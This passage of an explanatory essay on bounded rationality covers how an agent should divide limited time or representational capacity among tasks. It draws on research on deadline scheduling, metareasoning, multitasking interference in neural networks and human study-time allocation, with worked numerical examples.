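2. Give each slice to the decision with the highest marginal return, counting only decisions whose deadlines have not yet passed at that time.
3. On reaching an earlier deadline, add that decision to the list and continue back to the present.

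With small enough slices, the schedule comes as close to the best one as the designer wants, but the direction in which the slices are assigned matters. Suppose the driver again has ten units of time for watching the cyclist (12√x) and recalling the turn (6√x), but the cyclist will be gone after five. Working backwards, the driver gives the last five units to recall, because watching is no longer useful then. This lowers the marginal return on recall to 1.3, while the marginal return on watching stays at or above 2.7 throughout the first five units, so watching gets all of them and the total is 40.2.

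A driver who works forwards and always picks the higher marginal return will spend four of the first five units on watching and one on recall. Recall then gets the other five units as well, for a total of 38.7. The driver has used a scarce early unit on recall, which could have waited.

This greedy method is optimal if the agent knows the deadlines, returns diminish, the total value is the sum of the separate values, switching between decisions takes no time, and making the schedule takes negligible time. Dean and Boddy think that several of their assumptions are easy to relax in practice. The assumption that the values add up is not easy to relax, because it means that the agent gains nothing by coordinating its responses. If the robot has to fit two of the objects together, how long it should spend on one may depend on what it decides about the other.

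Without diminishing returns, even independent decisions are hard to schedule. Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that dividing deliberation time among anytime algorithms working on different problems is NP-complete. The hardness must come from performance curves with jumps or increasing returns, because Dean and Boddy's method divides the time quickly when returns diminish.

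### Options that expire

An agent's options can expire while it plans. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a traveller who could reach the airport by taxi or by bus. Working out the details of the bus journey is useful only if the traveller finishes before the bus leaves. If two plans each need five more minutes of thought and both expire in six, the traveller should work on one and drop the other, because spending three minutes on each would finish neither.

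The aim here is to finish at least one plan in time. If the plans fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failing, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. With known deadlines, the backward method therefore gives the best schedule if each further unit of time on a plan lowers the logarithm of its chance of failure by no more than the unit before. A plan meets this condition if it has the same chance of being finished in each minute, given that it isn't finished yet, but not if it can't be ready in less than five minutes. Shperberg and colleagues expect most real plans to violate the condition, with almost no chance of success up to some critical time and a rapid rise after it. They prove that the problem is NP-hard without the condition, even with known deadlines.

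If the deadlines are uncertain, a schedule fixed in advance may not be good enough. Shperberg and colleagues describe three processes that compete for four units of time:

- Process 1 has a 50% chance of success. It usually takes two units, but one time in ten it takes only one.
- Process 2 has a 50% chance of success and takes two units.
- Process 3 has a 60% chance of success and takes three units.

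The best fixed schedule runs process 1 and then process 2, and succeeds 75% of the time. A flexible agent can raise this to 75.5%. If process 1 fails after a single unit of time, the agent has just enough time left to run process 3, which is more likely to succeed than process 2. The gain is small because process 1 fails this early only one time in twenty. How far the best fixed schedule can fall short of a flexible agent is an open question.

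Their practical method is a greedy rule that chooses one unit of computation at a time instead of planning the whole schedule. It picks the process that offers the greatest reduction in the logarithm of the probability of failure per unit of time, assuming that the process gets the run length that suits it best. It runs that process for one unit and then chooses again. Averaged over many simulated problems, this rule found a plan in time in 77% of attempts, compared with 36% for giving every process equal turns. In the six cases small enough to solve exactly, it was three to seven percentage points below the best possible result. With diminishing returns and known deadlines, however, the backward method was usually better, and with 100 processes it reached 99%, compared with 81% for the greedy rule. Shperberg and colleagues report each method at its best settings, which may overstate the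 performance of both.

An agent can also act while it is still planning. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* notes that most search programs for such settings have a fixed rule for how many actions to commit to. Some always commit to a single action, and others to the whole path they have found. The paper explores letting the agent decide how many to commit to as it goes.

### Does the best program choose the best action?

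Shperberg and colleagues found their exact solutions with the *Bellman equation*, the basic equation for problems with many steps:

V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + E V(s′)].

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a, and s′ is the state that follows. According to the equation, the best policy takes the best action in every state. This is also a decomposition, but into states rather than processes. Once the agent knows the values of the next states, it can choose an action in each state without considering its choices in the others.

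*The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, a post on an online forum, argues that the equation fails when computation is limited because the program that does best overall may not take the best action in every situation. Russell and Subramanian gave a similar reason for judging programs instead of actions. On this view, one can judge whether a whole policy is rational for a bounded agent, but not whether a single action is.

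The post's example uses SHA-3, a function that scrambles data in a way that is very hard to reverse. A program receives 512 scrambled bits and has to guess how often the letter "e" appears in the original, written in hexadecimal (a notation with sixteen digits, 0 to 9 and a to f). A program that can't unscramble the bits should guess 8, because 512 bits make 128 hexadecimal digits and about one in sixteen will be an "e". (The post mistakenly divides 512 by 16 and gets 32.) The correct answer for the post's string is 10. A program could store this answer, but no program has room to store the answers for more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so the best program probably still guesses 8. A commenter objected that several originals can produce the same scrambled string, so there may be no single original. A scrambling rule that gives each original a different output avoids this problem,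 and the argument is otherwise the same.

One could reply that the post defines the state too narrowly. If the state includes what the machine has computed so far, then 8 is the best guess in that state, because the machine has no result that favours 10. The answer 10 is better only for someone who knows more. Hay and colleagues define their states this way, and the Bellman equation holds for their problem.

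Suppose the driver's main road is worth 10 on half of all trips and 11.6 on the rest. Recalling the back road, and stopping if X is 0, nets 0.35 on the first kind of trip and loses 0.05 on the second. A driver who always does this nets 0.15 on average. Checking the main road's value first would avoid the loss, but if the check uses up 0.05, the average falls to 0.125. The best program therefore never checks, and on half of all trips it starts a computation that produces a net loss. The Bellman equation still holds if the state includes the machine, which here means the driver's state of mind. Until the driver checks, that state is the same on both kinds of trip, and recalling X is the best next step from it.

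The reply works less well when the limit is on the size of the program. The Bellman equation gives the best next computation for every state of the machine, but the machine has to store those answers or work them out. Suppose checking the main road takes no time, but the rule for it would fill the driver's last free memory, which could hold a rule for roundabouts instead. Whether to keep the main-road rule now depends on how often the driver meets roundabouts, even though the two rules never apply in the same state. Because different situations share the memory budget, the driver can't settle each one separately.

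Adding the program to the state doesn't help, because the machine's next step then follows from its state and the equation has no choices left to maximise over. We can still use the equation to calculate what a given program is worth, but the only choice is which program to install. The post's argument is therefore right about limits on the program, though its example is mostly about missing information.

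Limiting the size of players' programs can change which strategies are in equilibrium in a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. If they play a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is best in the last round, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds, the machines have an equilibrium in which they cooperate almost throughout. The round-by-round argument no longer rules out cooperation, because each player chooses a whole machine instead of a separate move for each round.

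Designers can respond by searching directly among programs small enough to run. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay used reinforcement learning, which improves a program by trial and error, to find rules for choosing simulations in the board game Hex. The search started from the standard bandit method and found rules with which the program played better than it did with that method when it could run only a few simulations.

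## Tasks that share the same internal representations

Some tasks interfere with each other even when there is plenty of time for both. An experienced pianist may be able to talk while sight-reading, but most people find it hard to keep a three-digit number in mind while doing mental arithmetic, although each is easy alone. *Multitasking versus multiplexing* (Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues, 2014) discusses a similar contrast. People can learn fairly easily to repeat speech aloud while copy-typing a text, but find it much harder to read a text aloud while typing what they hear. Both pairs involve listening, looking, speaking and typing.

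Feng and colleagues explain the difference by the representations each task uses, which are patterns of brain activity that stand for things such as sounds or letters. Reading aloud and taking dictation both use representations of how words sound and how they are spelled. Each set can represent only one word at a time, and the two tasks need different words. Repeating speech needs only the sounds and copy-typing needs only the spellings, so they don't compete. The scarce resource here is a shared representation, which the agent can't split 60/40 between tasks.

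### Four tasks, two inputs and two outputs

Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, treat a task as a link from one kind of input to one kind of output. Suppose a person sees a word printed in coloured ink. They can respond to the colour or to the word, by speaking or by pressing a button, which makes four tasks:

| | Speech | Button |
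|---|---|---|
| **Colour** | Name the colour | Press for the colour |
| **Word** | Read the word | Press for the word |

Two tasks interfere directly if they share an input or an output. For example, naming the ink colour of a word and reading the word aloud both need speech. Two tasks interfere indirectly if a third, learned task links the input of one to the output of the other. Naming the ink colour and pressing a button for the word share no input or output, but attending to the word also triggers the habit of reading it, so a person who sees "green" in red ink will be drawn to say "green" when they should say "red".

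We can draw each task as a point and join any two that interfere. The maximum number of tasks that can run together is the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. A person who has learned only to name colours and to press buttons in response to words can do both at once. After learning to read words aloud, they can do only one at a time, even if nobody asks them to read. When a fourth task is added, every pair still interferes, so the limit remains one.

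To an observer, this person would seem to have a single central processor that handles one task at a time. Musslick and Cohen (2021) warn in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* that researchers can easily mistake the effects of even slight sharing for this kind of central bottleneck.

However, the rule for indirect interference is too strict. Repeating speech, copy-typing, reading aloud and taking dictation also link two inputs to two outputs. Anyone who can read aloud has a link from text to speech, so by this rule copy-typing should interfere with repeating speech, but people learn to combine those two fairly easily. The strength of each link must also matter. Petri and colleagues acknowledge that real interference comes in degrees and that two tasks can disturb each other unequally.

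### How many tasks can run together

Petri and colleagues tested the graph on 480 small neural networks, each trained on between 4 and 30 tasks. They fixed in advance which tasks would share a representation of their input. After training, they recorded each network's activity on one task at a time, and counted two tasks as sharing a representation if their activity patterns correlated above 0.8. The largest set of tasks without interference on the resulting graph almost perfectly matched the largest set the network could perform at once with 90% accuracy. Because Petri and colleagues imposed the sharing, the test shows how sharing limits performance, but not how much sharing a network would develop on its own.

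The number of conflicts grows quickly as tasks share more inputs and outputs. If every input and every output serves d tasks, each task interferes directly with 2(d − 1) others and indirectly with up to 2(d − 1)² more, for a total of at most 2d(d − 1). That maximum is 4 when d is 2, 12 when d is 3 and 40 when d is 5. By Petri and colleagues' formula for randomly scattered conflicts, about 73% of an agent's tasks can run at the same time if each conflicts with one other on average. That share falls to 44% with five conflicts per task and 23% with twenty.

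These percentages don't depend on the size of the network, so the largest set of tasks that can run together grows in proportion to it. They do depend on how the sharing is distributed. Suppose four inputs and four outputs form a ring, with each input linked to its two neighbouring outputs. Only two of the eight tasks can run together. Now suppose instead that one input is linked to all four outputs, and the other three inputs have four links between them, each to a different output. There are still eight tasks, but three can run together as long as the input with four links is not in use. Petri and colleagues find that, in general, uneven sharing allows more tasks at once for a given average amount of sharing.

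The largest set of tasks that can run together can be a poor guide to what an agent can do in practice, because it may not contain the tasks the agent needs. In a ring with 30 inputs and 30 outputs, a well-chosen set of 20 tasks can run together, but ten tasks picked at random have less than a 2% chance of all being compatible. *Multitasking Capacity* (2018) instead uses a worst-case measure, the fraction of tasks guaranteed to be able to run together in any set of k tasks with separate inputs and outputs. If each of ten inputs links to all ten outputs, that fraction is one tenth for ten tasks. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (2016) predicts that capacity declines as the average number of links per input or output rises.

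Petri and colleagues calculate how many tasks from a randomly available set an agent can expect to run together. This number grows far more slowly than the network, so as a fraction of the network's size it falls steeply. Part of that fall would happen even without interference, because an agent can't run more tasks than are available. If the available set stays the same size while the network grows, the fraction has to fall. In the ring, an agent faced with ten random tasks out of 60 would have to drop about 2.4 on average, and if the number of available tasks grew in proportion to the ring, the number it could run would too. Interference therefore still limits a large network, but how severely depends on how the number of available tasks and the conflicts between them grow with the network.

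Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They simulated networks with overlapping pathways and searched for the best control signal setting for each pathway. They put no limit on how many pathways a network could activate, and their measure of success favored using as many as possible. The best number of pathways to activate still fell sharply with even modest overlap, and network size made almost no difference. They suggest this could explain why people can do so few demanding tasks at once, although the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in controlling such tasks, has about three billion neurons.

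### Learning quickly or working in parallel

The brain could avoid interference by giving each task its own representations, but it would then learn more slowly. Suppose a person who can already read words aloud is learning to press a button for each word. They can connect their existing representation of words to the buttons, or develop a second representation of words just for this task. Musslick and Cohen explain that the first option is faster, but leaves the new task open to interference from reading. Shared representations also help a learner to generalise. Someone who sees a bird fly, and at another time sees a bird lay an egg, can learn that birds do both, because both observations can add to the same representation of birds.

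The better choice depends on how long the agent will use what it learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has to learn two tasks, each worth 1 per day that the agent performs it. With a shared representation, both are ready after 10 days, but the agent can perform only one at a time. With separate representations, both are ready after 40 days, and the agent can perform them together. Over T days, sharing is worth T − 10 and separation is worth 2(T − 40), so separation is better only if T is more than 70.

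| Days available | Shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | **40** | 20 |
| 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 90 | **120** |

If the agent needed only one of the tasks, it would do best to use the shared representation, however long it had, because either task would be ready 30 days earlier that way. A designer who studied either task alone would therefore choose sharing, which is the wrong choice for any agent that needs both tasks for more than 70 days. Haas and Klein argue that processes compete during an individual's development and over evolution as well as from moment to moment, and this is a case of competition during development.

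An agent may also be able to start with shared representations and separate them later. Musslick and Cohen review evidence that practising two tasks together can reduce the interference between them, and in some studies remove it. In brain imaging studies, the improvement is linked to neural representations of the two tasks becoming more distinct. The benefit carries over to similar tasks, but not to very different ones. These findings fit the network account, although better scheduling of the two tasks could also explain some of the improvement. Musslick and Cohen cite only unpublished work for the claim that people begin with shared representations. They knew of no direct test of their prediction that the amount of sharing determines how much people's performance suffers both when they do tasks together and when they switch between them.

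The same trade-off may limit perception and memory. If a red car and a grey house activate the same set of colour representations, the brain may be unable to tell which object is red unless it attends to one at a time. Musslick and Cohen also describe a model of visual memory in which each remembered item has its own sensory units, but these units all connect to a common network that keeps the items active. However many units the common network has, the items interfere once their patterns overlap. On this view, people could be limited to a few items in short-term memory even if the store were large.

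### Taking turns

Tasks that can't run at the same time can take turns. Musslick and Cohen argue that a main purpose of mental control is to restrict a shared representation to one task at a time. The agent then has to divide its time again, and switching uses some of that time because the pattern of activity for the first task persists. The more strongly the agent focuses on one task, the longer it takes to switch to the next.

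Suppose strong focus gives 95% accuracy but takes 3 units of time to establish after each switch, while weak focus gives 85% and takes 1 unit. If the agent switches every 40 units, strong focus is worth 0.95 × 37 = 35.2 per period and weak focus 0.85 × 39 = 33.2. If it switches every 10 units, strong focus is worth 6.7 and weak focus 7.7. An agent that has to switch often therefore does better with weak focus, even though strong focus is better for either task alone. Musslick and Cohen report simulations in which the best amount of control also falls as switches become more frequent, and report that models with tighter limits on control best fit people's behaviour when people have to switch often.

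### Why prices don't solve the problem

A driver might recall the next turn by picturing the junction or by remembering the words "second left". Suppose both take the same time, but picturing gives the right turn 90% of the time and the words 80%. For recall alone, picturing is better. But Feng and colleagues note that mental imagery uses parts of the visual system that also serve perception. Suppose the driver notices 90% of cyclists while remembering the words but only 60% while picturing the junction. If recalling the turn and noticing a cyclist matter equally, remembering the words is better overall, with a combined score of 1.7 (0.8 + 0.9) against 1.5 (0.9 + 0.6).

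A penalty on time can't correct this choice, because the two methods take equal time. The designer could instead penalize using the visual system. Any penalty above 0.1 would make the driver choose the words. But on an empty road, the same penalty would make the driver give up the better method without any benefit. The right penalty depends on which other task the driver is doing.

Indirect interference makes it harder to coordinate tasks with prices. If tasks interfered only by sharing an input or an output, the designer could price each input and output separately so that each went to its best use, as prices can do when each of several houses goes to a single buyer. But suppose that naming the colour is worth 3, pressing for the word is worth 2, and the two can't run together because the person has learned to read. The person should name the colour. To discourage pressing for the word,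 the designer would have to charge at least 2 in total for the word representation and the hand, although no other task is using either. If nobody wanted the colour named, the charge would have to be below 2 so that pressing for the word was still worthwhile.

Charging for each conflict doesn't help much either. Suppose each of the four tasks is worth 1, and at most one task in each of the six conflicting pairs can run. The prices then give an upper bound of 2 on the total value, but the agent can run only one task and achieve 1. For the indivisible jobs considered earlier, the relative gap shrank as the number of jobs grew. Here, with ten separate groups of four tasks, the bound is 20 and the agent can achieve at most 10. The relative gap stays the same because each new group adds its own limits, and the Shapley–Folkman bound depends on the number of limits.

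Separate analysis can also lead to too little sharing. Suppose developing a new representation takes 10 units of effort and would give each of two tasks a benefit equal to 6 units. Neither task justifies the effort alone, but their combined benefit of 12 does. Unlike time, a representation isn't used up when one task benefits from it, so the designer has to add the benefits across tasks before comparing them with the effort.

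### Attention as a divisible quantity

Psychologists have often treated attention as a quantity that people divide between tasks. Some assume a single supply for all tasks. David Navon and Daniel Gopher proposed in 1979 that there are several supplies, and Musslick and Cohen classify this as a theory in which tasks can share each supply. On either view, a person who gives more attention to one task should do gradually better on it and worse on the other.

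Researchers can plot this trade-off as a *performance operating characteristic*, a curve that shows the best performance on one task for each level of performance on the other. When the driver divides ten units between watching the cyclist and recalling the turn, the curve runs from 37.9 for watching and 0 for recall, through 26.8 and 13.4, to 0 and 19.0. If the tasks didn't compete, the driver could have 37.9 and 19.0 together. If the driver could do only one task per trip and varied which one from trip to trip, the averages would lie on a straight line, with 19.0 and 9.5 at its midpoint.

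But the curve doesn't show whether the driver divides attention at each moment or switches quickly between the tasks within each trip, since both divide the same ten units. Response times can be just as ambiguous. In a standard experiment, people respond to two stimuli in quick succession, and the second response slows as the gap between the stimuli shrinks. Suppose each task needs 100 milliseconds of perception and then 200 milliseconds in a central stage, and the second stimulus arrives 50 milliseconds after the first. If the central stage can handle only one task at a time, it finishes the first at 300 milliseconds and the second at 500. If the tasks share it equally whenever both need it, it finishes the first at 450 and the second again at 500, so only the first response distinguishes the two accounts.

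*Is multitasking efficient?* notes that experiments sometimes find a slower first response when the gap between tasks is short, which counts against a strict one-at-a-time bottleneck. But cross-talk could also slow the first response, so this doesn't establish that people divide a limited capacity between the tasks. In their review *Efficient multitasking*, Fischer and Plessow (2015) conclude that serial and parallel processing aren't mutually exclusive, and that an experiment's method affects how much parallel processing it can detect.

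Evidence about which tasks interfere is more useful. If attention were a single quantity, interference would depend only on how much each task needs, so pairing the same four skills differently shouldn't make them much harder. The contrast between copy-typing and dictation therefore favours specialised resources, though it doesn't show whether tasks can divide each resource between them. If tasks drew on a common supply, practising each one separately should reduce its demand and leave more for the other. But Musslick and Cohen report that practising two tasks together can help more than practising them separately, as one would expect if people also have to learn to keep the tasks apart.

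Musslick and Cohen repeat an earlier criticism of theories with many resources, that a researcher who finds an unexpected conflict between tasks can always propose another shared resource. The network account leaves less room for this if researchers first measure which representations tasks share, using activity recorded during single tasks, and then predict which pairs will interfere. Petri and colleagues did this for artificial networks and suggest that brain imaging might make it possible for people.

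### Conflict between tasks at different times

Tasks that never run at the same time can also conflict if they depend on the same limited set of representations. *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) measures this limit in bits. An agent that must go left for one reward and right for another needs one bit to tell the two cases apart. With no information about which case it is in, it can't reliably get both rewards. If both rewards lie to the right, it needs zero bits, because going right works for both.

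Turner and colleagues studied agents that start at the centre of a three-by-three grid. A goal appears in one of two places, with probabilities of either 50% each or 70% and 30%. The agent's internal representation carries a limited amount of information about its situation, and its choices match those of an agent with no limit as closely as this allows. Tasks conflict most when their goals call for different moves. A limited agent tends to favour a goal that is closer or more frequent, but it spreads its choices between goals that are equally easy to exploit.

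A task that needs more information for perfect performance can suffer less from a tight information limit. With goals at opposite edges of the grid, one bit is nearly enough for perfect performance, but performance drops sharply below one bit because the two goals have no moves in common. Goals in neighbouring corners need more information for perfect performance, but an agent with very little information does better on them than on goals at opposite edges, because some moves bring it closer to both corners.

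The tendency to spread choices depends partly on how Turner and colleagues score the agent. Suppose the goal is on the left 70% of the time, and the agent has only one move and no information about the goal. By their measure, the agent most closely matches an unlimited agent when it goes left with probability 0.7, which reaches the goal 58% of the time. Always going left would reach it 70% of the time, so an agent that maximises reward would specialise more than these simulations suggest.

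## How a budget is divided in practice, by people and by language models

Someone who knew both value curves and had no time pressure worked out the driver's best split of ten units, eight for watching the cyclist and two for recalling the turn. A driver who had to work out the split while approaching the junction would have to use part of the same second needed for watching and recalling.

### Deciding how long to decide

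Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, asked how an agent should divide a scarce resource between planning how to solve a problem and carrying out the solution. Planning can make the rest of the work much faster, but it leaves less time for that work.

For example, suppose a problem would take W units of time to solve as it stands, and spending m units rearranging it first cuts the solving time to W/(1 + m). The total time is then m + W/(1 + m), which is lowest when m = √W − 1.

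| Time to solve as it stands | Best time for rearranging | Lowest total time | Total time if the agent always rearranges for 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 40 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 15.3 |

To use this formula, the agent has to estimate W and do the calculation, which also takes time. Horvitz and Breese treat that time as a constant. If it is half a unit, an agent that calculates finishes the middle problem after 5.8 units, later than one that always rearranges for 2 units. On the longest problem, the agent that calculates finishes sooner, after 12.1 units instead of 15.3. An agent that meets only ten-unit problems should therefore never calculate, but one that meets problems of very different sizes may do better by calculating.

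The value of planning also depends on how much value an answer loses through delay. *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (2013, first published in 1990) applies the same approach to a program that calculates probabilities from a network of related variables. The program can search for a better way to group the variables before it starts calculating. The benefit of dividing time well between the two steps depended heavily on how the value of an answer falls with time. In the table's ten-unit problem, rearranging gains nothing if the answer is due in 12 units and finishing early adds no value, but the agent can't meet a 6-unit deadline without rearranging.

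The constant doesn't settle how long the agent should spend working out how long to rearrange. That decision also takes time, so the agent could ask how long to spend on it, and so on. An agent that had to justify every level before starting would never start, because each level takes a real machine at least some minimum time. Without that minimum, the total could be small: if each level took a tenth as long as the one below, all the levels together would take only about 1.11 times as long as the first.

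At some level, then, the agent has to follow a rule that it didn't work out on the spot. A designer, evolution or past learning can supply this rule, just as they can supply the best program for a bounded agent. If a designer uses 5,000 units of computation to find a rule that saves the agent half a unit per decision, the savings match the computation used in the search after 10,000 decisions. The designer also has to stop searching at some point, which may not be the best one, but can spread the computation over many more decisions than the agent is making at any one time.

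### When fixed shares win

The simplest rule is to give every process an equal share. For the driver (12√x for watching and 6√x for recall), splitting all ten units equally does as well as using one unit to find the best split of the other nine.

The same reasoning works for any two processes with values a√x and b√x. An even split of T units yields (a + b)√(T/2), and the best split of a smaller amount S yields √((a² + b²)S). The two are equal when the allocator has used up a fraction

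1 − (a + b)² / (2(a² + b²))

of the budget, however large the budget is.

| a and b | Lead of the best split over an even one | Most of the budget an allocator can use |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 and 6 | 5% | 10% |
| 12 and 3 | 17% | 26% |
| 12 and 1 | 31% | 42% |

In the last row, giving all ten units to the first process yields 37.9, nearly as much as the 38.1 from the best possible split. Careful allocation is most useful when the processes differ too much for equal shares to work well but not enough for the agent to ignore one of them.

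Allocators also make mistakes. Suppose one takes no time but sometimes confuses the driver's two tasks, giving two units to watching and eight to recall. When it does, the total is 33.9. This allocator has to be right about 74% of the time to do as well as an even split.

Fixed shares don't have to be equal. Suppose watching is worth 12 and recall 6 on nine trips out of ten, and the values are reversed on the tenth. The best fixed shares are then about 7.5 for watching and 2.5 for recall, which yield 41.7 on average. A perfect allocator could improve on that only if it used less than 0.36 of a unit to decide. The more regular the environment, the less of the budget an allocator can use for deciding and still do better than fixed shares.

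### Learning the shares

An agent can learn to divide its budget well without knowing the value curves. *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* proposes that people learn by reinforcement how much a given kind and amount of mental control is likely to be worth, and use these predictions to decide what to control and how much effort to put in.

Suppose the driver starts with five units for each task, moves one unit at a time to watching, and keeps each change if the results improve. The total rises from 40.2 to 41.4, then to 42.1 and 42.4, and falls to 42.0 with a fourth move. But the results of real trips also vary for other reasons. If their standard deviation is 5, the driver needs about 150 trips with each split before the first improvement exceeds two standard errors, and about 2,500 with each before the last one does. Learning can therefore find roughly the right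 shares quite quickly, and the driver loses little by never finding the exact ones.

Learned shares of the budget can be wrong when the situation changes, for example if the driver moves to a city with many more cyclists.

### Specialised units

An agent's structure can also fix part of how its budget is divided in advance. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) studies groups of decision-making units that can each process only a limited amount of information. Each unit has a habit, which is a probability for each possible response, and adjusts these probabilities to the situation. The limit, measured in bits, is on how far the adjusted probabilities can depart from the habit on average.

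Their example is a call centre that receives 24 kinds of call, divided into three topics, each with two subcategories of four kinds. The right response to a call is worth 1. A response meant for another kind of call in the same subcategory is worth 0.85, one meant for the other subcategory of the same topic is worth 0.7, and any other is worth 0. A single unit would need about 4.6 bits to get every response right.

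The first bits add the most value. If a unit responds without knowing anything about the call, the average value is 0.26. Knowing the topic, which takes about 1.6 bits, raises it to 0.79. One more bit identifies the subcategory and raises the average to 0.89, and the last two bits add only 0.11.

Gottwald and Braun then considered ten units, one with a limit of 1.6 bits and nine with a limit of 0.1 bits. They arranged the units in three levels. The first unit passed each call to one of three units in the second level, which passed it to one of six in the third. They did not tell the units what to specialise in. When they maximised the value of the whole system, the first unit sorted calls by topic, the second level sorted them by subcategory, and each of the last six units chose among only four responses.

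Each specialist then has its own small problem, but it is the right problem only if the units above sort the calls well. When Gottwald and Braun cut the first unit's limit to 1 bit and raised the second's to 0.5 bits, the first could no longer reliably distinguish three topics. It then worked better to have two units examine every call in parallel and together choose one of eight specialists.

Their method for finding specialities improves one unit at a time while the others stay fixed. It always settles, but the result can fall short of the best arrangement even when no single unit can improve it, as with the two friends who both head for the café. In a wider comparison of systems with up to three steps and ten units, hierarchies with specialists at the bottom generally did best. But each unit had its own limit, so the comparison doesn't show how to divide a common budget between coordinators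 and specialists.

### How people divide study time

Experiments on studying provide some of the most direct evidence on how people divide a budget. Typically, people see a list of items, such as foreign words with their translations, judge how well they know each one, and choose how long to study it before a test. In 2000 the psychologists Lisa Son and Janet Metcalfe found 19 published studies of such choices. Until then, the evidence had seemed to show that people spend longer on the items they find harder. One explanation was that people start with the hardest items and study each until they know it well enough.

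Later experiments made this harder to maintain. Under time pressure, people stop favouring hard items and often choose easier ones. When experimenters leave out the items people already know well, people also stop preferring the ones they think they know less well. Metcalfe proposed instead that people concentrate on a "region of proximal learning", the material just beyond what they already know, and soon give up on items when they aren't making progress. Researchers have since found that people often spend the most time on items of medium difficulty, as this account would suggest.

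The shape of the learning curve determines whether either habit is a good one. Son and Sethi (2006), in *Metacognitive Control and Optimal Learning*, worked out the best division of study time for different curves. If each further unit of study adds less than the one before, the learner should spend more time on the items they know less well. If learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off (an S-shaped curve), the best division can change in surprising ways with the time available.

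An example with two words shows this. Suppose the chance of remembering a word after z units of study is 1/(1 + e^(5−z)), a standard S-shaped curve. The learner has already studied a harder word for the equivalent of one unit and an easier word for the equivalent of four, so the chances of remembering them are now 2% and 27%. The table compares the division that maximises the expected number of words remembered with the best division under diminishing returns.

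| Units available | Harder word, diminishing returns | Harder word, S-shaped | Easier word, S-shaped | Words remembered, S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.64 |

With diminishing returns, the learner studies the harder word until it catches up and then treats the two equally. With the S-shaped curve, the learner should ignore the harder word when time is short. This changes at five units of time, where every division is equally good. When the time available rises from four units to six, the easier word's best share falls from 4 units to 1.5, although nothing about the word has changed.

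This resembles the way people turn to easier items under time pressure, and psychologists have taken Son and Sethi's analysis as support for studying whatever is currently improving fastest. That rule works for the first two rows of the table. But with six units, it gives the easier word five before the harder one gets any, and the learner remembers about 1.03 words instead of 1.24. The rule counts only the gain from the next unit, so it misses the faster progress that comes after a slow start.

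The experiments are better evidence that people respond to time pressure than that they divide time optimally. To test whether the division is optimal, researchers would have to measure each person's learning curve for each item. People usually remember hard items less well than easy ones despite studying them for longer, but this alone doesn't show a mistake, because time is best divided when an extra minute of study would help each item equally, even if the final scores differ.

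Some evidence suggests that people can divide their time usefully when they judge their own knowledge well. In a 2003 experiment by Thiede, Anderson and Therriault, people who judged more accurately how well they had understood a text made better choices about what to reread, and then performed better. *On the effectiveness of self-paced learning* cites other studies that found benefits from letting learners choose which items to restudy and when.

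### A few samples and many options

A person with a free evening and hundreds of films to choose from has to decide how many to look into, and for how long. Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models*, study an idealised version of this choice. The options look the same at first, and their true values come from a known distribution. The agent divides a fixed amount of time among them before getting any results, receives a noisy estimate of each sampled option, and picks the one that looks best.

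How many options an agent should sample depends on its *capacity*, which is the sampling time multiplied by the ratio of the variation between options to the noise in the samples. When capacity is small, the agent should divide its time equally among five options and ignore the rest, whatever the distribution of values. According to the formula, sampling four or six options gives about 99% of the improvement over random choice that sampling five gives, while ten gives 94%, twenty 80% and two 77%.

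The best number of options rises with capacity, but less than proportionally. If the values are spread evenly over a range, it grows roughly as the cube root of capacity, so it about doubles when capacity increases eightfold. Equal shares remained best in the numerical searches, which started from random divisions, but Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote did not prove that no uneven division could do better.

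The number five depends on time being finely divisible. *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* describes a related model in which the agent has a whole number of samples, each a success or a failure. With fewer than about six samples and mostly poor options, the best plan is to sample as many options as possible once each.

The best plan changes with the number of samples. Suppose each option's chance of success is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent picks the most promising option it has sampled. With four samples, trying four options once each gives the final choice a 65% expected chance of success, compared with 61% for trying two options twice each. With twelve samples, trying six options twice each gives 73%, compared with 67% for trying twelve options once each, because many of the twelve succeed and the agent can't tell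 which of those is best.

In the model with whole samples, finding the best division requires averaging the value of the best-looking option over every result the samples might produce, as *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* explains. People are unlikely to do this calculation while choosing a film, but a rule such as "look at about five and treat them equally" doesn't require it. Because the agent divides its time before seeing any results, evolution or earlier learning could have fixed the rule, which is why Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote connect their model with bounded optimality.

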